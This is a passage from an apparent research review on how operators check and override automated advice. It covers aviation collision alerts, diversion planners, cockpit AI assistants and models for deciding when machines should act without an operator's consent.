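| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the call-taker recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
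| Average time to recognise the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with instructions to give CPR | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The timing is the best evidence that call-takers made little use of the alerts. Those who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the computer suppressed the alert, call-takers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Those who saw alerts seem to have carried on with their questions and reached their own conclusions at their usual pace.

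In 22 of the 318 calls, or about 7 percent, the call-taker did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen. Some call-takers may have dismissed the alert, and others may not have noticed it.

The trial was less able to detect a benefit than its size suggests. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, because the model had outperformed call-takers by about that much across all calls. But the trial included only calls in which the model had raised an alert, and people evidently found those arrests easier to recognise too. Call-takers without the alert recognised 90.5 percent of them, so a ten-point improvement was impossible. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

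It is also unclear whether call-takers should have obeyed every alert. The researchers estimated that doing so would have led them to recognize 54 more cardiac arrests, but also to send out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how many ambulances are free. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that call-takers needed more training with the model and that the model needed to produce fewer false alarms.

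### How often pilots follow collision commands

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners issues commands, officially called "resolution advisories", that tell the pilot to climb, descend or level off, among other things. TCAS calculates these commands on the assumption that the pilot will begin to respond within five seconds and then change the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. Many pilots don't fit this assumption, or the one Boeing made about the 737 MAX.

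*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, and first published results from these data in October 2020. They examined 1,176 TCAS commands that lasted at least eight seconds and judged pilots' compliance by two definitions.

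Method A tests whether the aircraft had reached the commanded vertical speed eight seconds after the command. Method B tests whether its vertical speed had changed as much as possible by then, assuming a five-second reaction time and the standard acceleration.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
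| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The gap between 34 and 1 percent comes mostly from commands to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the command arrives and the pilot reacts after five seconds, the standard acceleration reduces the climb rate by about 1,450 feet per minute in the remaining three seconds. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A counts the response as opposite to the command, even though the pilot did what the designers of TCAS assumed. Method B counts the command as followed.

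Method B is the fairer measure of whether pilots accept the advice. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to include it in 2025 in its system for sharing flight data among airlines. Method A still records a real difference, because an aircraft that hasn't yet levelled off is closer to the other aircraft, whatever the pilot intended.

Changing the definition did little to raise the compliance rate for commands to climb or descend. Even under Method B, pilots correctly followed only 30 percent of the climb commands and 34 percent of the descend commands. For about a quarter of these commands, the aircraft did not respond or moved the wrong way.

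After eight seconds, 63 aircraft had not responded to a command to climb or descend. Four seconds later, 41 of those commands were still in force, and only one of the 41 aircraft had begun to move as commanded, so slow reactions don't explain the missing responses.

Some of these pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that it would miss them. Pilots often give this explanation for ignoring commands at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly and are easier to spot. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where this explanation is less convincing. They did not investigate the pilots' reasons, which can't be determined from radar that updates every four seconds.

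False alarms are a plausible cause. Level-off commands made up 65 percent of the total, and TCAS typically issues them when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond. The pilot knows the aircraft is about to level off, but TCAS bases its command only on how fast the two aircraft are closing. A pilot who delays will usually find that nothing happens, and may be slower the next time. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) also attributes part of the problem to frequent false alarms. It cites an earlier study in which 64 percent of pilots complied only partially and 23 percent manoeuvred the opposite way.

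Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL finding that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. Without the same definition of "correct", we can't compare these results with the figures above to tell whether pilots have become better or worse.

Ignoring a command is occasionally dangerous. Among encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile of each other, Michalski and Drozdowski found 17 climb commands that pilots did not respond to. The vertical gap in these cases averaged 297 feet and was once only 24 feet. In the two encounters where the pilot followed a climb command, the gap was more than 600 feet. These samples are tiny, but a EUROCONTROL review found a similar danger. Of the seven most serious losses of separation it examined in 2015, two involved a pilot who did not follow a TCAS command, and only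 luck prevented a collision.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept following the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

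The Tupolev's crew rejected correct advice from TCAS because it conflicted with a clear order from an air traffic controller, which they were already obeying. It would be unfair to attribute their decision simply to distrust of a machine. German investigators later found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

IATA guidance now tells pilots to follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states the same obligation. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, draws the same lesson from the Überlingen collision.

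The collision also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The system can reverse its commands if one aircraft moves the wrong way, but the version in use at Überlingen did not do so. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes this safety problem and a second one, in which pilots who meant to obey the command "Adjust vertical speed" often moved in the wrong direction. In an initial calculation, the combined risk was one collision every three years in European airspace.

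Version 7.1 of TCAS addressed both problems and replaced the confusing command with "Level off". In the 2022 study, which assumed that all aircraft had this version, Method B found an opposite response to only one of 759 level-off commands. That suggests the new wording works, although nobody has applied Method B to the old wording. Some pilots who appeared to reject the advice had therefore misunderstood it, and more trust in the system would not have prevented that.

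Lack of training probably explains only a few of the remaining cases. According to a summary of the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 percent of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

The post-Überlingen rule that crews should follow TCAS over a controller would work poorly for choosing a runway. TCAS takes precedence because it coordinates two aircraft within seconds, and a controller who intervenes can unknowingly break that coordination. When a crew is deciding where to land, the controller may be the only person who knows that the planner's top-ranked runway has slush on it.

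## What helps operators check a plan in time?

Displays that show the system's confidence as it changes have some experimental support, as does training in which operators experience the automation's errors. However, the evidence comes from studies of recovering from aircraft icing and supervising a simulated industrial process, not of checking emergency plans. Explaining a ranking makes pilots trust it more, but there is little evidence that explanations help them reject a wrong one.

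A good measure should help operators catch wrong recommendations and keep right ones without taking too much time. A measure can meet one of these aims and fail another. A rule that crews must call the tower before accepting any runway would catch the slushy runway in the earlier example, but it is useless to a crew with one minute to decide. Ratings of trust and satisfaction don't show whether a measure meets any of the three aims. The pilots who tried the filtering dial liked it, although it had no significant effect on their decisions.

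### Explaining the ranking

The original ELP display hid the planner's risk figures and gave the crew only two-letter codes. In a study for the US Air Force, with a co-author from NASA, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested what happens when pilots see more. Twelve commercial pilots each worked through six diversions around Denver on a set of slides, two at each of three levels of explanation:

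- **Control:** the weather, runway, approach and facilities for each option, with a map of the route, but no assessment by the ELP.
- **Value:** the same information, plus the ELP's estimate of the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 34 percent.
- **Logic:** all of this, plus separate ratings for the route, the approach and the runway, each with a reason, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

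The slides listed the options in random order, and the pilots ranked them. In half of the scenarios, the ELP had all the relevant information that the pilots had. In the other half, it did not have the reason for the diversion, which was a sick passenger, a shattered windshield or a loss of cabin pressure. It might then rank the airport with the safest landing first, even though another airport had a better hospital nearby.

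The researchers compared each pilot's ranking with the ELP's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Information available to the ELP | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the pilot's | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Reason for diversion missing | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the ELP had the same information as the pilots, showing them the percentage brought their rankings closer to the ELP's, and adding the reasons had no further effect. When the ELP lacked a relevant fact, a useful explanation would have left the correlation between the pilots' rankings and the ELP's low. It stayed low with the percentage alone but rose to 0.42 when the reasons were added. This rise could be due to chance, because each figure averages only about 12 rankings and the differences between explanation levels were not statistically significant in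 either condition. Ho and colleagues nevertheless acknowledged that the explanations may have been too convincing.

They also compared each pilot's ranking with a consensus ranking. In the scenarios where the ELP lacked a fact, the correlation with the consensus was 0.72 in the control condition but 0.48 with the reasons. This is weak evidence that the reasons drew some pilots towards the ELP and away from their colleagues. However, the consensus was only the participants' own typical ranking, so it isn't an independent standard of the right answer.

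An explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. If the ELP rates a runway as excellent because it is long and the wind blows straight down it, the pilot can confirm both reasons and still overlook a passenger who needs a hospital. The reasons come from the same model as the ranking, so they leave out the same facts. Training had told the pilots in general terms that the ELP had no information about passengers' condition or an airport's resources.

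Pilots trusted the ELP more when it explained more, and the difference between the control and logic conditions was significant. But pilots gave these ratings after every two scenarios, and the ELP might have lacked a fact in both, one or neither, so the ratings can't show whether pilots trusted it more when it had all the facts. This evidence doesn't fully support the report's conclusion that explanations help operators place "appropriate trust" in a system.

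All twelve pilots preferred the version with reasons, and one said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed." The pilots had no time limit, so the study can't show whether the reasons would help under time pressure.

Pilots who don't get enough explanation want more. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) had 35 professional pilots act as ground operators and use the ELP to help a pilot who was flying alone. The ground station's larger screen had room for routes and written explanations, but participants said they understood the top recommendation in only 73 percent of trials. One wrote, "No clue why the recommendations were picked."

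In more than 80 percent of trials, participants looked at another option before accepting the top one, but 43 percent of those who did so looked at only one alternative. The script required them to end up with the ELP's top option, so the study couldn't measure override.

One participant complained that the ELP didn't explain why it hadn't recommended the closest airport. This suggests that an explanation would be more useful if it compared the top option with the one the pilot would expect. For example, the planner could display that the closest airport is eight minutes nearer but has a 28-knot crosswind, which the crew could check with one radio call. A longer account of the top runway's merits would take more time to read without identifying which fact to check.

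### Showing the system's confidence

A crew can't tell from a planner's average reliability which recommendations to check. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them, the crew has to check all 100 to find the errors. Suppose the planner assigns high confidence to 80 recommendations, 99 percent of them right, and low confidence to the other 20, 54 percent of them right. A crew that checked only those 20 would examine about nine of the ten errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, checking 20 recommendations would cover only about two errors.

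McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested a display of a decision aid's confidence on the icing problem, where a pilot who misjudges the location of the ice may choose the wrong recovery. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually.

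The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The stalls and reversals are better evidence than a trust rating because they reflect how the pilots flew the aircraft.

The result may not fully apply to choosing a runway. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft getting worse within seconds, but a crew flying to the wrong airport may feel nothing unusual until landing, so they would have to act on the confidence figure alone.

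The confidence figure also accounts only for errors the planner can detect. A programmer can make it fall when a weather report is an hour old or two reports disagree. But a planner with no data on diverted traffic would have recommended Hanover with high confidence, because bad weather was the only problem it could detect there.

Outside aviation, the results are mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes one study in which people trusted a model less when shown that its inputs were highly uncertain, and another in which showing uncertainty as a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also saw the model's overall accuracy. Lower trust helps only if it increases rejection of wrong advice more than rejection of right advice.

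### Changing the order of work

A designer can also delay the recommendation, for example by hiding the ranking until the crew has chosen a runway. The crew then has to look at the facts without a suggested answer, and any disagreement with the planner shows where a check is needed. In the luggage X-ray experiments, the shorter time limit didn't worsen the performance of people who inspected the image before they saw the aid's advice.

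Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which is another reason not to choose a design by its popularity.

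In an emergency, choosing a runway before seeing the planner's output can take too long. In the hardest weather, some ELP crews took far longer to find a runway from a plain list than with the full planner. Forcing crews to choose first would remove the planner's advantage in the conditions where it was largest. A designer could instead ask for a provisional choice within 30 seconds, but the crew might then become attached to a hurried guess.

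In another design, the operator makes the plan and the computer criticises it. A crew that chose the snowy runway at Colorado Springs, for instance, would get a warning about the crosswind. The crew stays involved in the planning, and the program interrupts only when it finds a fault. In a 1999 experiment by Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues, laboratory workers identifying antibodies in blood made fewer errors when a computer critiqued their work.

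With a critic, the crew again has to produce a plan before it gets any help. Pilots who had to enter their own plans in Pritchett's trajectory planner reported more work and landed later. Crews will also learn to ignore a critic that warns them too often, as they do any alarm that is usually false. If it gives no warning, they may assume that the runway is fine, even though the program has no information about the runway's surface. To reduce that risk, the critic should list what it has checked.

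The planner could also show the facts and its own limits before any ranking. In the slushy-runway example, it might display "weather report 58 minutes old" and "runway surface not confirmed", so the crew would know what to check. The continuous support in the Hanover experiment applied a similar idea during normal flight, when pilots have time to read, although its apparent benefit could have been due to chance.

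During an emergency, every extra line an operator has to read delays the decision. General warnings are unlikely to be worth the delay, since adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference to the students in Skitka's study. A short list of doubts specific to the flight is more likely to help, but it can only include gaps the designers have thought of.

Showing one or two unconfirmed facts beside the top option is probably the best of these designs for a fire on board, because it adds only seconds. A crew with a slow fuel leak has time to choose a runway before opening the list. No experiment has compared the three designs in a flight emergency, so these are judgements based on how long each would probably take.

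### Training with wrong advice

An advantage of training is that most of the effort comes before the emergency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Participants then had to open certain information to verify each diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how much of it they opened.

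Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of the information. Many participants still checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The researchers concluded that exposure to errors reduces the risk but might not eliminate it.

Exposure to one kind of automation error may not prepare people for another. In a second experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of the 24 participants with a diagnostic aid that sometimes failed to report a fault. These participants later monitored the system more closely and made fewer omission errors than those who had only been warned about missed faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and made no fewer commission errors.

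The participants seem to have learned about a particular weakness of the aid instead of becoming more careful in general. A crew trained on outdated weather reports might learn to check the time of a report but still not consider the traffic at Hanover. A course could include several kinds of error, such as a missing runway or a wrong aircraft model, but a planner may fail in a way that no instructor anticipated.

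The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias also reduced their commission errors but did not eliminate them.

A training course also needs plenty of correct plans. If every exercise contains a bad plan, crews may learn to reject good ones too. Instructors should therefore score both how often crews accept bad plans and how often they reject good ones. They should also time the checks, because a pilot who finds every error may still take too long to do it.

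### A second crew member

A second person is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the first person's. If each pilot misses 40 percent of wrong recommendations and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that in 30 percent of cases the ranked list misleads both pilots in the same way, and that in the other 70 percent each pilot independently misses one error in seven. Each pilot still misses 40 percent of errors overall, but about 31 percent of errors are now missed by both. Although neither pilot is less skilled, the second catches far fewer of the errors the first misses.

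The experiments on student pairs and two-pilot crews suggest that a shared bias of this kind is a real danger. A second person can also defer to a colleague. In the study by Dao and colleagues, some ground operators said that deferring to the captain's decision was a reason for the top choice.

An airline could try to keep a pilot's judgement separate from the planner's ranking. While one pilot opens the planner, the other could get the latest runway reports and say which runways are acceptable before hearing the ranking. In a damaged aircraft, the second pilot may be fully occupied with flying, so a dispatcher might have to do this instead. The dispatcher would need to get the reports from a source other than the planner.

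### Language-model assistants in the cockpit

Language models can answer a pilot's questions in ordinary speech and search long manuals quickly, but they can also give wrong answers fluently. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study* (2025), tested two assistants with 23 pilots in a simulator. One was Claude 3 Opus, a language model that answered when asked and could search aviation documents. The other, LISA, gave short warnings without being asked, using rules and machine learning based on reports of past accidents.

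The pilots flew a heavily loaded Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft, from a mountain airport in extreme heat. On the first flight the engine was slightly short of power, and the only safe response was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the language model did so, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight the engine worked normally and pilots had up to two attempts. All of the pilots with LISA reached a safe altitude, compared with 36 percent of those with the language model.

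Only two of the eleven pilots in the language-model group used the model on the second flight. It gave both wrong advice about the flaps, which should have been fully up for take-off, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, so the advice matched what many pilots already believed. Asking these pilots to choose a flap setting before seeing the model's answer would probably not have helped, because the answer would have looked like independent confirmation.

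Arnold and colleagues say the model led directly to the two crashes. It clearly made matters worse, but at least five of the nine pilots who didn't use it also failed to reach a safe altitude, so these two pilots might have crashed anyway. The study had no group without an assistant for comparison.

LISA's success does not show that it improved checking. The flights recreated the kind of accidents LISA had been built from, so its warnings suited them well and a pilot could succeed by obeying them. The experiment would have needed some wrong warnings to show whether pilots could reject them. One new pilot ignored LISA's advice and then blamed it for not preventing the accident, which is a clear case of underreliance.

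Newer models still make errors that a crew would have to catch. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, with no human pilots and no access to the emergency checklists. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6 percent of its runs without breaking a safety rule, but it succeeded in all three attempts at only 53.4 percent of the tasks. A model with access to the right checklist might do better.

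In two-thirds of the failed runs across all the models, the model achieved the most important goals but missed other required steps. Such errors are hard to catch because every step the assistant proposes may be correct. The pilot has to notice what is missing, which usually means comparing the answer with the checklist. Some models also repeatedly gave reasons that were sensible for aircraft in general but contradicted the handbook for the aircraft they were operating, much like the flap advice.

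*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with an AI assistant and one without. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists for guidance. The team measured the pilots' workload, decision-making and ability to diagnose confusing failures. It was still analysing the data in January 2026 and does not appear to have published the results by October.

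In an earlier and more ambitious prototype, *LeRAAT*, the Stanford group (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator so that it could combine live flight data and weather with the aircraft's manuals. An assistant like this could help the pilot check its advice if it showed the relevant passage of the manual beside it. If it showed only its own summary, the pilot would still have to look up the passage.

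In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Middleton and colleagues (2025) measured pilots' brain activity to estimate workload and adapted an assistant's visual, spoken and written cues to that estimate. Giving an overloaded pilot less information could save time, but it could also leave out the fact that would show a recommendation was wrong.

Other recent trials have shown that assistants can operate in flight, but not whether pilots check them. In May 2025, four test pilots flew a light aircraft with a digital co-pilot from the European DARWIN project, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. The simulated emergencies included an incapacitated pilot and a sick passenger, for whom the system could suggest a diversion. The announcement gives no figures on the pilots' decisions.

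Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that Beacon AI's assistant, Murdock, completed five flights on Air Force refuelling aircraft in August and September. Beacon AI says crews keep all authority over decisions, but the report contains no data on how they used Murdock's advice.

The European JARVIS project may provide more relevant evidence. Its researchers used eye tracking to record where pilots looked while working with a digital assistant, and also recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. If researchers added some wrong recommendations, the same method could show whether pilots looked at an independent source before accepting them.

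## When should the machine act without waiting for the operator?

A machine should act without waiting if giving the operator a veto would do more harm than good. A veto does good when the operator replaces a wrong plan with a good one. It does harm when the operator replaces a good plan with a bad one, or when the situation gets worse while the machine waits for an answer.

### A simple model of the veto

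Four quantities decide the matter:

- *r* is the chance that the planner is wrong.
- *g* is the chance that the operator turns a wrong plan into a good one.
- *h* is the chance that the operator turns a good plan into a bad one.
- *D* is the expected loss from delay.

Suppose that carrying out a bad plan always costs 1 and carrying out a good plan costs nothing. If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is *r*. If the operator can reject the plan, the expected loss is *r* × (1 − *g*) + (1 − *r*) × *h* + *D*. The veto therefore helps if

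*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *h* + *D*

The table uses *g* = 0.40, *h* = 0.05 and no loss from delay.

| Chance that the planner is wrong | Loss the veto prevents | Loss the veto causes | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.0475 | Worse |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.040 | Better |

Giving a veto to an operator who corrects 40 percent of wrong plans and spoils 5 percent of good ones reduces safety when the planner is wrong 5 percent of the time. Good plans are then 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the operator has many more chances to spoil a plan than to correct one. The veto improves safety only when the planner is wrong more than about 11 percent of the time. If delay adds an expected loss of 0.05, this threshold doubles to about 22 percent.

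This result depends heavily on the assumption that following a wrong plan and spoiling a good one are equally harmful. If following a wrong plan were ten times as harmful, the same operator's veto would help as long as the planner was wrong more than about once in 80 emergencies.

The model also shows why a catch rate is not enough. An operator who rejects 60 percent of wrong plans but finds a good replacement for only two-thirds of those has a *g* of 0.40. An operator who rejects 15 percent of good plans and replaces a third of those with bad ones has an *h* of 0.05.

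### What studies would have to measure

Few studies measure all of these quantities. Experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, so their studies can't estimate *r* for a planner in service. Many studies record whether people reject advice but don't assess what they choose instead. Hardly any estimate how much risk the delay adds.

The diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how little we can conclude from the existing data. All 16 pilots who saw recommendations accepted the sound one, Paris, and seven of them avoided Hanover because of the traffic. If we count the seven alternatives as good, *g* is about 0.44 and *h* is zero, so a veto that added no delay would help no matter how rarely the planner was wrong. But with only 16 pilots, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on *h* is 0.17, and at that value the veto would help only if the planner were wrong more than about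 28 percent of the time.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a more general method for deciding whether a person or a machine is better at detecting a failure. It requires each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the base rate of failures.

Suppose a person misses 10 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal cases, while a machine misses 1 percent and raises a false alarm in 5 percent. A miss is a loss of 100 and a false alarm is a loss of 1. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, the expected loss per case is about 0.02 for the person and 0.05 for the machine, so the person is better. If a failure occurs once in ten cases, the losses are about 1.01 and 0.15, so the machine is much better. The error rates are the same in both situations,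 but misses make up a larger share of the expected loss when failures are common.

This comparison is for choosing whether a person or a machine should decide. An operator with a veto decides after seeing the machine's answer, which can change their judgement, as it did for the pilots who flew between the thunderstorms. An operator's error rate when working alone is therefore a poor substitute for *g* and *h*.

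Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For instance, an airline might accept a slightly higher average loss to make the worst accidents less likely.

### Authority that depends on the time left

The best choice in an emergency can change within a few seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analysed an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue into the air. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

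The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles. Suppose the aircraft is gaining four knots a second and the alert sounds at four knots below V1. A pilot who takes two seconds will begin to stop at four knots above V1, when stopping is no longer the right decision.

Inagaki's model makes three main assumptions:

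- The sensor that detects engine failures can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misunderstand the situation, or hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is true.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the situation.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss, given that an alert had sounded, for different ways of dividing authority between the pilot and the computer. He found that the pilot should decide far below V1, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. He had concluded in a 2000 paper that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

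In the simple model, *D* rises steeply as the aircraft approaches V1. It may therefore not be worth waiting at 140 knots for a pilot who would be worth consulting at 80, even if the pilot's judgement is just as good.

Better displays don't seem to remove the need for this transfer of authority. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But when he tested improved displays with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with them than when authority could pass to the computer.

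Inagaki's mathematical proof depends on its assumptions. An engine failure is one of several reasons to stop, and he notes that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. AIN (2015) described a review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews rejected 143,000 of them, and 97 of those rejected take-offs ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21 percent of the 97 involved an engine failure. A computer with the authority to stop an airliner would therefore have to handle many events that an engine sensor can't identify, and its error rate for those events might be much higher.

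### When the constraints keep changing

Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the study of walking routes on the Moon, drew almost the opposite conclusion from time pressure. In a 2004 paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, she accepted that high automation often suits rigid tasks where the system is unlikely to fail, but argued that it is a poor choice for decisions with many external and changing constraints, because no decision aid can be perfectly reliable there. One of her examples was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

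The disagreement with Inagaki is smaller than it looks. At V1, a computer has to choose between stopping and continuing, on a runway of known length. Both this decision and the choice of where to land can be urgent, but a computer is much more likely to be wrong about where to land, because it has to account for storms, closed airports, passengers' injuries and damage that may get worse.

Cummings gives a good reason to expect a high *r* when constraints keep changing, but this doesn't establish that people should make the decision, because the same changes can overwhelm a person. If an operator has five seconds but needs at least a minute to understand the situation, *g* may be close to zero. A veto would then add very little safety, however unreliable the machine was.

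When neither the operator nor the machine can make a good decision in time, the machine might take an action that leaves later choices open. For example, it could level the wings or climb away from a mountain without committing the aircraft to an airport. The crew could then choose the airport with more time and information.

Some automatic actions are also narrow enough that the machine is unlikely to be wrong. Inagaki's example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. When a warning sounded that they were about to hit the ground, they responded immediately but failed to retract the brakes. Inagaki could hardly imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together, and he suggested that the aircraft could retract the brakes automatically. Such a system would need far less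 information than one that chose a runway.

### Consent before action and a veto during it

On the ten-level scale of automation, a machine at level 5 acts only if the operator consents, and one at level 6 acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. They differ most when the operator doesn't respond, because then only the level 6 machine acts.

Suppose the operator fails to respond in 10 percent of emergencies, and the machine's plan is wrong 5 percent of the time. If doing nothing would certainly destroy the aircraft, requiring consent means losing it whenever the operator is silent, which is 10 percent of emergencies. If the machine instead acts unless the operator vetoes its plan, the aircraft is lost in those silent cases only when the plan is wrong, which is 0.5 percent of emergencies. But if the aircraft is in level flight with hours of fuel left, doing nothing may be harmless.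 Requiring consent then adds no loss, while a machine that acts without it will sometimes begin a bad diversion.

An operator who does not respond may agree with the plan, may not have noticed it, or may be unconscious. The machine should therefore treat silence as permission only when doing nothing is more dangerous than following its plan.

Letting the operator veto an action after the machine has started it saves time, but the veto's effect depends on what the machine has already done. A crew can reverse a turn towards the wrong airport more easily than a landing. The machine may also have put the aircraft into a state where switching off the automation is no longer enough, as with the 737 MAX.

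The operator also has to know how to object. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, in which the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot pushed the nose down to continue the landing, but didn't follow the right procedure for cancelling the climb. The autopilot was not designed to recognise force on the controls as a veto, so it treated the push as a disturbance and counteracted it.

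Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a leak in a nuclear reactor. They compared a machine that waits for the operator's consent, one that acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time, and one that acts automatically and reports afterwards. The veto arrangement gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while automatic action reduced the operator's workload the most. No people took part, so the results depend on the reliability and workload that the researchers assumed.

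Laboratory experiments on who should switch on automation have produced mixed results. In one that Inagaki cites, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to use the automation. In another, leaving the decision to people appeared less beneficial when workload could rise suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should have. If operators most need help when they are overloaded or tired, a system that waits for them to ask may act too late.

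### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of their height while concentrating on a target. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014 to prevent such crashes. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and flies a recovery if a collision is imminent.

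Inagaki described the concept before it entered service. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes no further action if the pilot does so aggressively. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and avoids the ground. He classified this as level 6, because the pilot has a short time to make the automatic action unnecessary.

Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment at which it can still save the aircraft, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Acting earlier would leave a larger margin, but fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that interrupted them every time.

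Waiting also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help. If the pilot were unconscious in 100 of 100,000 steep dives, a system that took over at the start of every dive would rescue an unconscious pilot in only one of every 1,000 takeovers. If 99.9 percent of the conscious pilots pulled up before the last two seconds, about 100 conscious and 100 unconscious pilots would still be diving, so half of the takeovers at that point would rescue someone unconscious. Some of the remaining conscious pilots may need help too.

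A conscious pilot can override the automatic recovery to stop an unnecessary manoeuvre, such as one caused by an error in the terrain map. But with two seconds left, even an alert pilot has hardly any time to diagnose such an error. The system could not require the pilot's consent before acting, because the pilots who most need the recovery, such as those who are unconscious, can't consent.

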